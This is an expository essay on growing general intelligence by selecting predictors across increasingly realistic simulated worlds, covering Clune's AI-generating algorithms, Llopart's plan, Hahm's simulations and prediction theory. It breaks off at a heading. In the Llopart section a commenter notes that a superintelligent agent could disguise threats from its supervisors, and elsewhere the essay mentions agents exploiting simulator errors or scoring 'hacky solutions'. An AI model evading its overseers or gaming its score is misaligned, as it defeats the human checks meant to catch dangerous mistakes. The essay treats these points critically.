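# Can agents trained against increasingly accurate models of reality acquire general intelligence through selection pressure?

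## What is the proposal?

Several researchers have proposed growing a general artificial intelligence instead of designing it part by part. In the simplest version, a computer runs a population of small learning systems that each try to predict what will happen next in a simple artificial world. The designers keep the more accurate systems, make altered copies of them, and move the copies to a richer world that resembles reality more closely. They hope that after enough rounds, the survivors can work out how an unfamiliar world behaves, and act well in it, after only a little experience. The idea has no single author, and the published versions differ more than this summary shows.

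### Basic terms

An agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions. Its environment is the system it observes and, where allowed, acts on, such as a kitchen for a household robot, a board and an opponent for a chess program, or a set of software tools for an office assistant. A pure predictor is the limiting case of an agent, whose only output is a forecast. For example, a weather program takes in measurements and predicts the weather but does not affect it.

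A policy is the rule an agent uses to turn its observations so far into an action. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes it as a ~ π(· | h, g), where h is the history of past observations and actions, g is the task, and π gives a probability to every available action. The history matters because a single observation is rarely enough. For example, a robot facing a closed cupboard has to use what it saw when the door was open.

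A reward is a number that shows the agent how well it is doing. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026) use a racing game as their example in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*. The actions are steering, speed and braking, the observations include the track on the screen, and the reward is one for reaching the finish and zero otherwise. A discount factor below one reduces the value of later rewards, so a fast lap is worth more than a slow one.

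A world model is a representation inside an agent that lets it predict how its environment will change, including in response to its own actions. Someone carrying a full cup of coffee slows down before a corner because they expect the coffee to spill if they don't. Their world model produces that expectation, and their policy uses it to select the slower pace.

There are two main ways to improve such systems. Gradient descent works on one neural network. It calculates how a small change to each parameter (the weights, or numbers that determine the network's behaviour) would affect the network's error, adjusts the parameters to lower that error, and repeats the process. Selection works on a population. It scores each member, discards those that score worse, and keeps or copies the rest, sometimes with variations.

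Either method can be an outer process that shapes an inner one. The forum essay *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* gives the example of Pac-Man, where the inner algorithm takes in the pixels and produces moves, and the outer algorithm, usually gradient descent, edits the inner one so that it plays better. Natural selection was the outer process that shaped the brain.

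General intelligence here means the ability to do well across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, after limited experience of each. Zhu's formal goal for a "generalist agent" captures part of this. It asks for the single policy π that maximises

E over e and g [ E [ Σ r(s, a) ] ],

which is the total reward r for the actions a taken in states s, summed over an episode and averaged over environments e and tasks g. The average alone does not guarantee generality, since an agent could memorise a separate answer for every environment if the same ones kept coming back. Hoppmann and Scholz describe the usual safeguard. Researchers hold some tasks out of training altogether, let the agent adapt to each of these within a small fixed number of attempts, and measure its performance only then.

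### Two things called a model

The word "model" has two meanings here. One is the external model of reality in which the agent trains, such as a physics engine, a driving simulator or a learned simulator (a model trained on recorded data that generates an environment for agents). The other is the world model that forms inside the agent. When a pilot trains in a flight simulator, the simulator is the external model, and the pilot's feel for how the aircraft will respond is the internal one. Zhu notes that researchers use "world model" for both, and for several things in between.

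A simulation can be accurate when the agent's world model is not, and vice versa. A trainee could pass every test in an excellent flight simulator by memorising sequences of switches, with hardly any internal model of flight. Another could understand a crude simulator perfectly and still crash a real aircraft. There are therefore two gaps, one between the agent's world model and the simulated world, and one between the simulated world and the real one. Selecting accurate predictors creates pressure to close only the first. The designers, or whatever process supplies the environments, have to close the second. They do not need to copy everything, because, as Zhu points out, a model has to capture only the properties that matter for its purpose.

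### The pipeline, step by step

A toy case shows how the parts fit together.

1. The designers create a varied population, say a thousand small neural networks with random weights.
2. Each network watches a ball bounce around a box. Before every frame it assigns a probability to each position where the ball might appear next.
3. The designers score the forecasts by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to what actually happened. A network that gave the true position a probability of 0.9 incurs a loss of about 0.11. At 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6, so confident mistakes cost a great deal.
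4. They keep the hundred networks with the lowest loss and fill the empty places with copies that differ slightly at random. They repeat this until the scores stop improving.
5. They enrich the environment. A second ball arrives, then gravity, then a screen that hides part of the box, then objects that move when pushed. Once there is something to push, the networks need a way to act as well as to forecast.
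6. They go on in the same way through graded environments (a sequence ordered from simple to rich) towards worlds that look like workshops or streets.

If the designers score the networks only after long practice in the same box, they select for knowledge of that box. General intelligence in the sense above also requires fast learning. Selection favours fast learning over stored facts if each network can learn during its lifetime, every trial takes place in a new box, and the loss counts from the first frame. A network that works out the new rules quickly then has a lower total loss.

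### Three design choices

Proposals of this kind differ in what selection acts on. In the toy case, it acts on a network's weights. It can also act on the architecture, meaning the arrangement of the network's parts, or on the learning algorithm by which a network changes with experience. Current systems already search over both. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) reports an AI system that generated 1,350 candidate architectures over 1,773 rounds. Of these, 105 beat DeltaNet, a human-designed architecture, the best by 0.97 points. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) applies selection to learning algorithms, and prompts a language model to invent a completely new rule for updating an agent from its states, actions and rewards. Both differ from the toy pipeline because a capable AI system proposes the variations. They suggest that selection can improve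 architectures and learning algorithms, but they do not show that a population of simple agents could achieve the same improvements without that help.

The second choice is whether the score measures prediction, reward or survival. Prediction gives feedback at every moment, because each new observation tests the last forecast. Reward may come only once, at the end of a task, but it measures what the agent achieves. Survival needs no separate scoring, because only agents that last long enough to reproduce leave copies.

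The third is where the environments come from. People can build them by hand, an algorithm can generate them, or a simulator learned from recordings of the real world can produce them. Hand-built environments are easy to understand but slow to make. An algorithm can generate any number of environments, but they may have little to do with the real world. Learned environments start out closer to reality but contain the simulator's errors.

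### Clune's AI-generating algorithms

The most developed proposal comes from Jeff Clune, a computer scientist then at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming. In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) contrasts two routes to general AI, by which he means, roughly, AI at least as smart as humans. On the manual route, researchers invent building blocks such as memory, attention and planning, and eventually have to combine dozens or hundreds of them. On the other route, they write an AI-generating algorithm, which learns as much of the AI system as possible by itself.

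Such an algorithm has three "pillars". The first is the automatic search for architectures. The second is learning the learning algorithm, often called meta-learning, and Clune describes two families of it. In one, the outer process looks for starting weights from which a few steps of gradient descent are enough to master any task of a given kind. In the other, it trains a recurrent network (a network with a running memory) whose weights stay fixed during its lifetime, so the network learns through changes in its internal activity. The third pillar is the automatic generation of environments, including the reward that defines success in each and the order in which the agent meets them. Clune considers this the hardest and least studied pillar. His group's first attempt at it, POET, generates obstacle courses together with the simulated robots that cross them.

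Clune thinks scoring the agents directly on intelligence would fail, even if people agreed on a test. Bacteria would all get the same result on an IQ test, so it could not guide a search that starts from bacteria. A score can also reward small improvements that lead to a dead end. He accepts that aiming at a chosen task can work when the learner is already close to it. For general AI, he prefers an "open-ended" search, which keeps producing new challenges and solutions to them, and he expects general AI to eventually be one of the solutions. Der Spiegel (2026) describes the same idea as an algorithm that keeps looking for harder problems and learns from each one.

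In terms of the three choices, selection acts on architectures and learning algorithms, the score is the reward that each environment defines, and an algorithm generates the environments. Unlike the toy pipeline, Clune's scheme requires neither selection in the strict sense nor realism. He rejects the label "evolutionary" because gradient descent or another optimiser could run the outer loop just as well. He calls the approach "a bet on learning in simulated worlds", and he expects a truly general learner to adapt to our world by itself, however strange its training was. He leaves open how to keep the generated worlds relevant to ours, but mentions confining them to a simulator with our laws of physics as one possibility.

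Clune's case rests on evolution, which produced human intelligence, and on the history of machine learning, in which learned components have tended to replace hand-designed ones. His clearest example is computer vision, where visual features learned by networks displaced hand-written ones from about 2012. In nearly all of that history, though, people still chose the tasks. Automating that choice too is a much larger step, and Clune says he is highly uncertain which route will reach general intelligence first.

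The idea now has commercial backing. Clune, in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, treats "self-improving AI" as another name for AI-generating algorithms and says he co-founded Recursive Superintelligence to work on it. The Star's *Notable researchers join US$4bil effort to build self-improving AI* (2026) put the company's value at more than US$4 billion, a figure that reflects investors' confidence rather than results. According to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, the team plans to begin with AI that improves AI and then move on to other sciences. This differs from starting with a simple artificial world.

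### Llopart's two-stage plan

Martí Llopart's forum essay *How to develop safe superintelligence* is much less formal. It proposes first finding the best general learning algorithm and only then teaching it about the world. The search starts with a benchmark of 57 Atari games plus chess, go and shogi, and with MuZero as the program to beat. MuZero, made by the company DeepMind, learned these games without being told the rules. An evolutionary search then builds new algorithms from basic mathematical and logical operations, as Google researchers had done on a small scale in AutoML-Zero.

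A candidate replaces the champion if it reaches superhuman play on the same hardware either faster or with a shorter program, and is no worse on the other measure. The length limit is meant to keep out specialised knowledge, since a short program has little room for facts about particular games. Llopart would then test the winner on unseen games. Finally, he would have it search for better learning algorithms, and if it did this substantially faster than the evolutionary search had, it would take over the search.

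One commenter objected that the rule rewards empty progress, because a program that wastes time in a pointless loop can beat its parent by wasting slightly less, and its offspring can do the same almost without end. The commenter added that the search could get stuck, that reusing the "unseen" games would let through specialists that happened to suit those games, and that learning games faster is not the same as improving oneself faster. Llopart replied that AutoML-Zero had not fallen into such loops, that the unseen games would change in every cycle, and that designing algorithms is itself a kind of game. Only the answer about changing the games is convincing. By Llopart's account, AutoML-Zero selected for performance on small image-recognition problems, so its success is weak evidence about selection for speed and brevity. The experiment would have to test whether skill at Atari carries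 over to designing algorithms.

In the second stage, the agent controls a computer and gains access to more sources of information in steps. At first it can use a stock-trading site, Reuters, Wikipedia and Twitter, and it trades with imaginary money. It starts trading with real money once its predictions have proved reliable. If it earns consistently, it gets access to YouTube and Google search, and after it has mastered at least two kinds of paid work, it gets the whole internet. The agent is scored throughout on money earned per second, because Llopart takes general intelligence to mean the ability to do any economically relevant task that a human can do. Accurate prediction therefore counts only to the extent that it helps the agent earn money. The environment is the real world, so there is no simulation to get wrong, but the agent's mistakes have real consequences. Llopart relies on human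 supervisors to catch the dangerous mistakes, and another commenter replied that a superintelligent system could disguise a threat from any supervisor.

### Hahm's naturalistic simulations

In *Designing Naturalistic Simulations for Evolving AGI Species* (2022), Christian Hahm of Temple University drops the explicit score. He argues that no agreed measure of intelligence exists and that any single number invites "hacky solutions". In his design, agents show their fitness by surviving and reproducing. Each agent has a genome that sets some parameters of its mind, such as decision thresholds, and some of its body, such as limbs and sensors. All agents have the same core reasoning system, which does not evolve.

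The selection pressure comes from a strict economy of virtual atoms. Everything in the simulated world is made from a finite stock of these atoms, which agents eat and use for upkeep, growth and offspring. A light sensor, for example, might require two red atoms and two green ones. When an agent dies, its atoms return to the environment. An agent's motivation comes from its body. When its energy atoms run low, it receives a desire for the taste of sweetness and has to work out for itself how to satisfy it.

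Hahm warns that without limits on energy, the world would fill up with simple creatures that only multiply. The world must also be harsh enough to drive improvement, but not so harsh that everything dies. Any fixed hardship stops driving improvement once a species has overcome it, so he proposes confining the species together, where each improvement in one makes life harder for the others. A person builds the starting world by hand, and the agents then make it richer. But this competition does not bring the simulation closer to reality, and an agent could become very good at outwitting its neighbours without learning any physics that holds outside the simulation.

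The paper proposes a design and reports no experiments. *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026) describes a similar later project at Harvard's Kempner Institute, in which 10,000 agents lived on a 1,024 by 1,024 grid with no explicit goals or reward signals. The researchers saw intelligent behaviours emerge and found that rich sensory input and large, stable environments were key. This supports Hahm's view that selection can work without a score, though behaviour on a grid is far from general intelligence.

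### What has to be true

None of the three authors selects agents purely for accurate prediction in increasingly realistic worlds. That version of the proposal combines several claims, and evidence for one does little to establish the others.

1. Pressure to predict favours general methods over a growing collection of tricks, one for each environment.
2. What agents learn in simple artificial worlds helps them in richer ones, so that they do not have to start again at every stage.
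3. Accurate predictors capture the laws behind their data, and so keep working when conditions change.
4. Good prediction turns into competent action. Llopart's and Hahm's agents act from the beginning and so avoid a separate conversion, but they give up the constant feedback that prediction provides.
5. Environments can get harder at a pace the agents can follow, without becoming trivial or hopeless.
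6. The environments come close enough to reality that agents do not succeed by exploiting a simulator's mistakes. Clune's version instead needs a learner so general that it can cope with the difference.
7. The whole search fits within the computing power that people can afford.

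## Why might pressure to predict produce general intelligence?

The first claim on that list was that pressure to predict favours general methods over a growing collection of tricks. Theorems about prediction, compression and learning support this claim, as does an informal argument about what a system must know to predict something as rich as human writing. However, the most powerful theorems concern ideal predictors that nobody can build, and nobody has proved the informal argument, which concerns real systems.

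### Prediction and compression

Log loss, the score in the toy pipeline, also measures how well a predictor can compress data. A good code gives short labels to common things, as Morse code gives a single dot to the letter E. In an ideal code, an outcome with probability p gets a label of log₂(1/p) bits, which is also the log loss in bits. An outcome with a probability of 1/2 gets a one-bit label, and an outcome with a probability of 1/8 gets a three-bit label. The toy case used the natural logarithm, which gives the same quantity in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

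Suppose Ann wants to send Ben a year of weather records from a desert where it rains one day in a hundred, and they share a predictor. If the predictor gives rain a probability of 1/2 every day, the year takes 365 bits. If it gives rain a probability of 1/100, a dry day takes 0.014 bits, a rainy day takes 6.6, and the year takes about 30. Arithmetic coding packs the fractions of a bit together. Ben can decode the message because he runs the predictor on the days he has already received, which gives him the same probabilities Ann used to encode the next day. If rainy days tend to come in pairs, a predictor that accounted for this would save a few more bits.

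A compressor can also be used as a predictor, because a code that gives an outcome a label of L bits amounts to a forecast that the outcome has probability 2^(−L). Finding a better predictor of some data is therefore the same task as finding a better compressor of it.

This gives a first reason to expect general methods. If Ben has no predictor, Ann must send him one too, so memorising no longer helps. A table of all the sums of two numbers below 1,000 has a million entries, while a program that adds them takes a few lines. Counting the loss from the first frame of every new box, as in the toy pipeline, penalises memorising in a similar way.

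### Selection as Bayesian updating

Bayes' rule states how to revise beliefs after an observation. Multiply the probability of each hypothesis by the probability that the hypothesis gave to what happened, then rescale the results so that they add up to one. Selection does the same thing to a population of predictors if each one leaves copies in proportion to the probability it gave to the observation:

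new share of i = (old share of i × pᵢ) / (sum over all j of old share of j × pⱼ),

where pᵢ is the probability that predictor i gave to the outcome. *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (2017) sets the two rules side by side. The selection rule is the replicator equation of evolutionary theory, with accuracy as fitness. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, treats hypotheses as replicators in this way, and Harper, in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009), draws the same parallel.

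In a hypothetical example, three predictors with equal shares predict four outcomes. Each time, the first gives the outcome that occurs a probability of 0.5, the second 0.9 and the third 0.1.

| After outcome | Share of the 0.5 predictor | Share of the 0.9 predictor | Share of the 0.1 predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 33.3% | 60.0% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 23.4% | 75.7% | 0.9% |
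| 3 | 14.6% | 85.3% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 8.7% | 91.3% | 0.01% |

The last row follows from the products. The three predictors gave the whole run probabilities of 0.5⁴ = 0.0625, 0.9⁴ = 0.6561 and 0.1⁴ = 0.0001. These add up to 0.7187, and 0.6561 is about 91% of that.

The population's collective forecast is the average of its members' forecasts, weighted by their shares. In this example, the probability it gives to the outcome that occurs rises from 0.50 to 0.71, 0.80 and then 0.84. Its total log loss is 1.43 nats, compared with 0.42 for the best member. The difference of about 1.01 nats is the extra loss from not knowing in advance which member would forecast best.

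That price has a ceiling. With N predictors and equal starting shares, the probability that the population gives to a whole sequence is the average of the N individual probabilities. An average of N positive numbers is at least 1/N of the largest, so

loss of the population ≤ loss of its best member + ln N.

For three predictors, the ceiling is ln 3, or 1.10 nats. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) derives its main results from the same property, called dominance. The ceiling applies to the total extra loss, however long the sequence is and whatever produced it. A population of a million predictors loses at most 13.8 nats more than its best member, about the loss from guessing twenty coin flips. Over a long sequence, the extra loss per observation is negligible.

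*Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (2026) points out that selection matches Bayes' rule exactly only in infinite populations without mutation. In a population of a thousand, a predictor with a tiny share can disappear by chance and never return. The toy pipeline is harsher, because it keeps the hundred best-scoring networks and deletes the rest, including any good ones that had a run of bad luck. Bayes' rule, by contrast, eliminates a hypothesis only if that hypothesis gave zero probability to something that happened.

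Selection is also broader than inference. Harper notes that Bayes' rule is a special case of the replicator equation, in which a member's fitness can depend on everyone else in the population. In Hahm's design, a creature's success depends on its neighbours, so selection there need not reward accurate beliefs about the world. A population is not essential, however. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) cites earlier research showing that the same equations describe how individual agents learn by trial and error. This is consistent with Clune's approach, which is indifferent to which optimiser runs the outer loop.

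### Why variation matters

The bound compares the population with its best member, which may itself predict poorly. Selection only changes the shares of existing predictors, so if all of them are wrong, the least wrong one takes over. Shalizi proves a general version of this result. Under certain conditions on the data and the starting shares, the share of each wrong hypothesis shrinks exponentially, at a rate equal to how much worse its forecasts are than those of the best available hypothesis.

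His main example shows how a population's forecasts can keep improving without ever becoming as good as possible. A coin is tossed repeatedly, with heads recorded as 0 and tails as 11, so the 1s always come in runs of even length. Each predictor in the population bases its forecast on a fixed number of recent symbols, called its window. If the window contains only 1s, it doesn't show whether the run so far is odd, in which case another 1 must follow, or even, in which case either symbol can follow. This happens less often with longer windows, so selection keeps favouring them and the forecasts keep improving, but no window is long enough to eliminate the problem. A much simpler predictor could eliminate it by storing only whether the current run is odd or even. If that predictor isn't put in the population, selection alone will never produce it.

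Mutation has to supply such candidates. It also complicates the Bayesian picture, since a mutation can introduce a hypothesis that had no share before or turn a good one into a bad one. The theory therefore explains how selection ranks candidates better than it explains where the good ones come from. In the toy pipeline, small random changes to the weights would have to turn a long window into a counter, possibly through intermediate forms that predict worse than either.

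### Solomonoff induction

In theory, one way around this problem is to put every candidate into the population at the start. Doubling the number of predictors raises the bound by only ln 2 nats, or one bit. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, so a population containing every program of that length would lose at most n bits more than the best of them. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff extended the idea to programs of every length.

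Since there are infinitely many programs, they cannot all have the same share. Solomonoff's method gives larger shares to simpler hypotheses, meaning those with lower Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces x on a fixed universal computer, one that can imitate any other. Rathmanner and Hutter compare a thousand 9s in a row, which a one-line program can print, with a thousand random digits, which the program has to contain in full. A hypothesis ν, meaning a rule that gives a probability to every possible sequence of observations, gets a starting share of 2^(−K(ν)), so each additional bit of complexity halves the share. As in the table, each hypothesis then gains or loses share according to its accuracy, and the forecast is the average of the hypotheses' predictions, weighted by their shares.

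We can also get nearly the same shares by running a universal computer on a program made of random coin flips and calculating the probability that its output begins with the data seen so far. Any particular program of n bits has probability 2^(−n), so short programs contribute most of the total. This favors simple explanations without anyone adding that preference by hand.

If the true process is μ, its starting share is 2^(−K(μ)), and the total extra log loss cannot exceed K(μ) × ln 2 on average. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) gives the related bound that Solomonoff proved in 1978 for sequences of 0s and 1s:

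E [ Σ (M − μ)² ] ≤ K(μ) × ln 2 / 2.

Here M is the probability that Solomonoff's method gives to a 1 at a given step, μ is the true probability, Σ adds up the squared differences over infinitely many steps, and E takes the average over the sequences that the true process could produce. For a process that a 1,000-bit program can describe, this average is at most about 347. Even if the method runs forever, its probability will therefore be off by ten percentage points or more at no more than about 35,000 steps on average. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* calls this the key result that justifies using the method for long sequences of low complexity.

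So a single learning rule can learn to predict every computable process without prior knowledge of that process. This is the best theoretical evidence that prediction has a general solution. But no computer can carry out the rule exactly, because it sums over infinitely many hypotheses and no procedure can determine in general which programs will keep producing output. A computer can approach the right answer from below but cannot know how close it is. Solomonoff also proved that no computable predictor can meet the bound for all computable processes, so a better algorithm would not solve the problem. A population of real networks can at best approximate the method, and the bound does not show how good the approximation will be.

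### The Legg–Hutter measure

Solomonoff's predictor observes its environment but does not act on it. Accurate forecasts are enough for good decisions when a decision does not affect what happens next, because one can choose the option with the lowest expected loss. In an example adapted from Rathmanner and Hutter, a patient has a 10% chance of cancer. The loss is 1 for missing a cancer and 0.01 for treating a healthy person. The expected loss is therefore 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for treatment and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for doing nothing, so treatment is better even though the patient is probably healthy. An agent whose actions change its environment faces a harder problem, because it has to forecast what would follow from each possible action.

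Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, use this setting to define intelligence itself. Informally, they define it as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ over μ in E [ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ) ].

- π is the agent, represented by its policy.
- μ is one environment, which gives a probability to each possible observation and reward that could come next.
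- E is the set of all computable environments in which the total reward cannot exceed 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, so 2^(−K(μ)) is its weight. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit description about one in a million.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's intelligence, which is the weighted sum of its rewards.

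Zhu's formal goal for a generalist agent and Legg and Hutter's formula both average reward over environments, but Legg and Hutter's also specifies the set of environments and the weight of each. The agent does not know which environment it is in and cannot store a separate answer for each of infinitely many, so it has to learn. IBM's Deep Blue, which played chess at the highest level, scores very low on this formula because it can only play chess, which is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A crude program that tracks which actions brought rewards and usually repeats the best one scores higher.

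The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined earlier. AIXI gives every environment μ a starting weight of 2^(−K(μ)), updates the weights from experience, and picks the action with the highest expected future reward. In effect, it combines Solomonoff's predictor with a planner. This is the closest the theory comes to linking prediction with general intelligence. To be as intelligent as possible by this measure, an agent with universal prediction would need only a reward and enough computation to plan.

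AIXI and the universal intelligence measure are both incomputable. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that a computer can only approach the measure's exact value in the limit, which makes a practical test hard to build. The measure also gives most of its weight to very simple environments. A workshop or a street has a long description, so an agent could score well and still be useless there. And although AIXI shows how useful perfect prediction would be, a population of imperfect predictors might never come close to it.

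### The informal argument

Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) makes an argument about systems that people can build. It appeared shortly after OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model trained to predict the next piece of internet text. The essay describes what a model has to learn as its loss falls.

| Loss in bits per character | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing, so it guesses at random |
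| About 5 | How often letters and spaces occur |
| 3–4 | Words, punctuation and plurals |
| Just under 3 | Which words tend to appear together |
| About 2 | Enough grammar for sentences to start making sense |
| 1–2 | Enough to sound human for a few sentences |
| About 0.7 | What a person knows |

A model first makes large gains by learning the easy regularities. Its remaining mistakes include writing that ice cream "melts" in a freezer, or mentioning that a character is alive ten sentences after his death. A model can avoid these mistakes reliably only if it represents, in some form, what freezers do and what death is. Each such mistake is rare and adds very little to the average loss. In Branwen's example, a model that always picks the right pronoun for "Janelle" gains less than 0.02 bits per character over a model that guesses. He concludes that the last bits are the most valuable because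 they require most of what people call intelligence.

Branwen has a similar explanation for why a network would learn general methods. He thinks of a large network as a collection of many smaller models. Those that memorise facts or rely on superficial patterns learn fastest and do well at first. A network can probably store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general method of addition would need. But it cannot store every sum on the internet, so with enough examples the most efficient way to keep lowering the loss is to learn to add.

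The argument depends on the loss getting that low. Branwen lists several reasons why it might not. The world might not contain enough text to teach the subtle things, the models might be far too small, or they might go on absorbing facts without learning to reason. He thinks GPT-3 largely answered these doubts, since its loss fell in line with earlier trends and it could learn new tasks from a few examples. He also admits that nobody could predict which abilities would appear at which loss. The smooth fall in loss is therefore much better established than the link between loss and intelligence.

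The final gains are also hard to select for because they are so small. A test has to be long enough to distinguish predictors that differ by a ten-thousandth of a bit. If it is too short, survival depends on luck, and the selection pressure disappears where, on Branwen's account, it matters most.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that the pressure to predict human text continues after a model is as clever as the people who wrote it, because predicting a text can be harder than writing it. For example, anyone can multiply two large prime numbers and write down the product followed by the primes. To predict the primes from the product, a model would have to factorise it, which is far harder. The results section of a scientific paper reports observations that perhaps no human was clever enough to predict. A person can make a mistake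 effortlessly, but a model that predicts the mistake needs to know how that person thinks. Yudkowsky draws on a remark by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that learning to predict text means learning to predict the processes that produced it.

A good objection in the post's comments is that the training goal shows what would lower the loss but reveals little about what a network with limited size and data will actually learn. Yudkowsky himself says that GPT will not factorise large numbers. His defenders reply that he only meant to refute the idea of a ceiling at human level, and he is right on that narrower point. Another commenter observed that predicting the signals from a human retina would be just as hard in the limit as predicting the internet. If so, any sufficiently rich environment could supply the same pressure as text. The Astral Codex Ten essay *Next-Token Predictor Is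 An AI's Job, Not Its Species* likewise argues that the human brain predicts its next sensory input in much the same sense that a language model predicts text.

Simple environments limit how much a network can learn. Once it has learned how a ball bounces in a box, its loss can fall no further. This is the theoretical reason for graded environments. Each new environment must contain regularities that the surviving agents have not yet learned, or the selection pressure stops.

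Even in a rich environment, a predictor can achieve low loss in different ways. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) says that the training goal forces a language model to keep everything in the data that helps with prediction, but leaves it free to memorise and to use superficial correlations. Experiments are needed to find out whether real predictors learn the underlying laws. There are some signs that what they learn applies beyond their training data. For example, language models can compress images and audio. *Scaling Laws for LLM Based Data Compression* suggests that they may adapt to repeating patterns within a file, or that training may have taught them statistical patterns common to many kinds of data. Both would be general skills, though modest ones.

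*The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* (2025) disputes the stronger claim that a perfect predictor of text would be superintelligent. Some people argued that such a predictor could complete "The solution to alignment is:" just as it could complete "5 + 4 =" (alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend). However, the correct continuation of a text is whatever its author would have written. Most authors can add 5 and 4, but nobody has yet written down a complete solution to alignment, so a perfect forecast would probably be another incomplete proposal. A predictor might be capable of a better answer than the author's, but something other than prediction would have to lead it to give that answer.

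### The no-free-lunch theorems

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready made famous in the 1990s, show that every learning method does equally well on average when all possible problems count equally. This seems to rule out general learning.

If all sequences of a thousand 0s and 1s are equally likely, then after any beginning, half of the possible continuations start with a 0 and half with a 1, so the past contains no information about the future. A predictor that always gives each symbol a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 per symbol. A predictor that learns an apparent pattern from the past and gives one symbol a probability of 0.9 does worse, because its loss is 0.11 half the time and 2.30 the other half, or 1.20 on average. The ln N bound still holds, but only because the best member of the population is also guessing.

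The usual reply is that this average has little to do with the world people live in. Nearly all sequences are noise. Fewer than one in a thousand of any given length can be compressed by at least 11 bits, because there are too few short programs. Counting all sequences equally therefore means assuming that the world has almost no regularities. Legg and Hutter avoid this assumption by giving simpler environments more weight. They need unequal weights anyway, because there are infinitely many environments, and they argue that a preference for simple explanations is part of what people mean by intelligence. For example, someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10, even though the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same four numbers followed by 58.

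*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes measuring performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to simplicity behind the weights. The weights also depend on the choice of universal computer. Rathmanner and Hutter concede that any string, however complicated, has a complexity of 1 on some universal computer. They exclude such computers by assuming a "natural" one, but they have no rigorous definition of "natural". The theory therefore assumes, rather than proves, that the world is simple in a suitable sense.

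I think the reply succeeds anyway as far as the proposal is concerned.

The proposal can work without such a proof, as long as the training environments share enough regularities with reality, such as objects that persist, causes that act on nearby things, and laws that stay the same over time. Selection can then build expectations of these regularities into the surviving agents. The theorems still rule out an agent that learns well in every conceivable world, and they imply that agents from environments with the wrong regularities will carry the wrong expectations into our world.

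### Legg's complexity result

*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) gives the other formal objection. For any computable predictor of 0s and 1s, there is a sequence in which it gets every symbol wrong, produced by running the predictor and writing down the opposite of its forecast at each step. This sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor, because the program that produces it is just the predictor plus a short instruction to flip each forecast.

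It follows that a simple predictor cannot master all moderately complex sequences. Suppose a predictor eventually stops making mistakes on every sequence with a Kolmogorov complexity of up to n bits. Its flipped sequence cannot be one of these, so it must have a complexity of more than n. The predictor is about as complex as its flipped sequence, so its complexity must also be roughly n or more. Legg also shows that a complexity only slightly above n is enough. The result holds even with unlimited time and data, and he extends it to agents that learn from rewards. It appears to rule out a small, elegant core of intelligence that a search might find by chance.

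Another theorem in the same paper shows that the sequences that demand complex predictors are also extremely slow to compute. If a program can produce the first n symbols of a sequence in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, for all large n, then one short, fixed predictor can learn that sequence. At each step, the predictor runs all programs up to a certain length for a limited time, keeps those that match the data so far, and follows the first one on a fixed list. It could learn to predict any world that people could simulate in practice. But it could need around 10⁶⁰ steps to predict the symbol after the hundredth, so nobody could run it. A useful predictor probably has to store a great deal of knowledge to save time.

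Flipped sequences are also rare in nature. A falling stone, for example, does not depend on anyone's forecast of it. They can arise between competitors, because an opponent who can predict an agent's moves can choose the reply that hurts the agent most. They therefore matter more for designs in which agents compete, such as Hahm's, than for predictors of physics.

If a predictor needs high Kolmogorov complexity, a short selection program cannot produce it by running for a simply described time in a simple, fixed world without outside randomness. The program and the world together would already be a short description of the predictor. Random mutations can supply the extra bits, and a richer environment can supply them in a more useful form, as facts and regularities that improve its forecasts. This is a second theoretical reason to enrich the environment as the population improves.

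Legg's last theorem gives some support to selection. It shows that above a certain complexity, no proof can establish that a particular predictor learns to predict all sequences up to that complexity, even if it does. Legg puts this threshold at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of axioms and reference computer. He concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. Selection is suited to this because it can keep a candidate that works without any proof of why it works. But it can test a candidate on only finitely many sequences, so it cannot establish how general the candidate is either.

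## Do models trained on more complex artificial worlds become more capable elsewhere?

The pipeline only works if what agents learn in simple artificial worlds helps them in richer ones. Since 2024, several groups have tested a small version of this claim by training a network to predict an artificial world made of cells, then measuring how well the same network learns puzzles, chess or English text. The networks only make predictions, and they learn by gradient descent, so these experiments test transfer (performance gained in one task from training in another) and barely test selection.

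### Cellular automata

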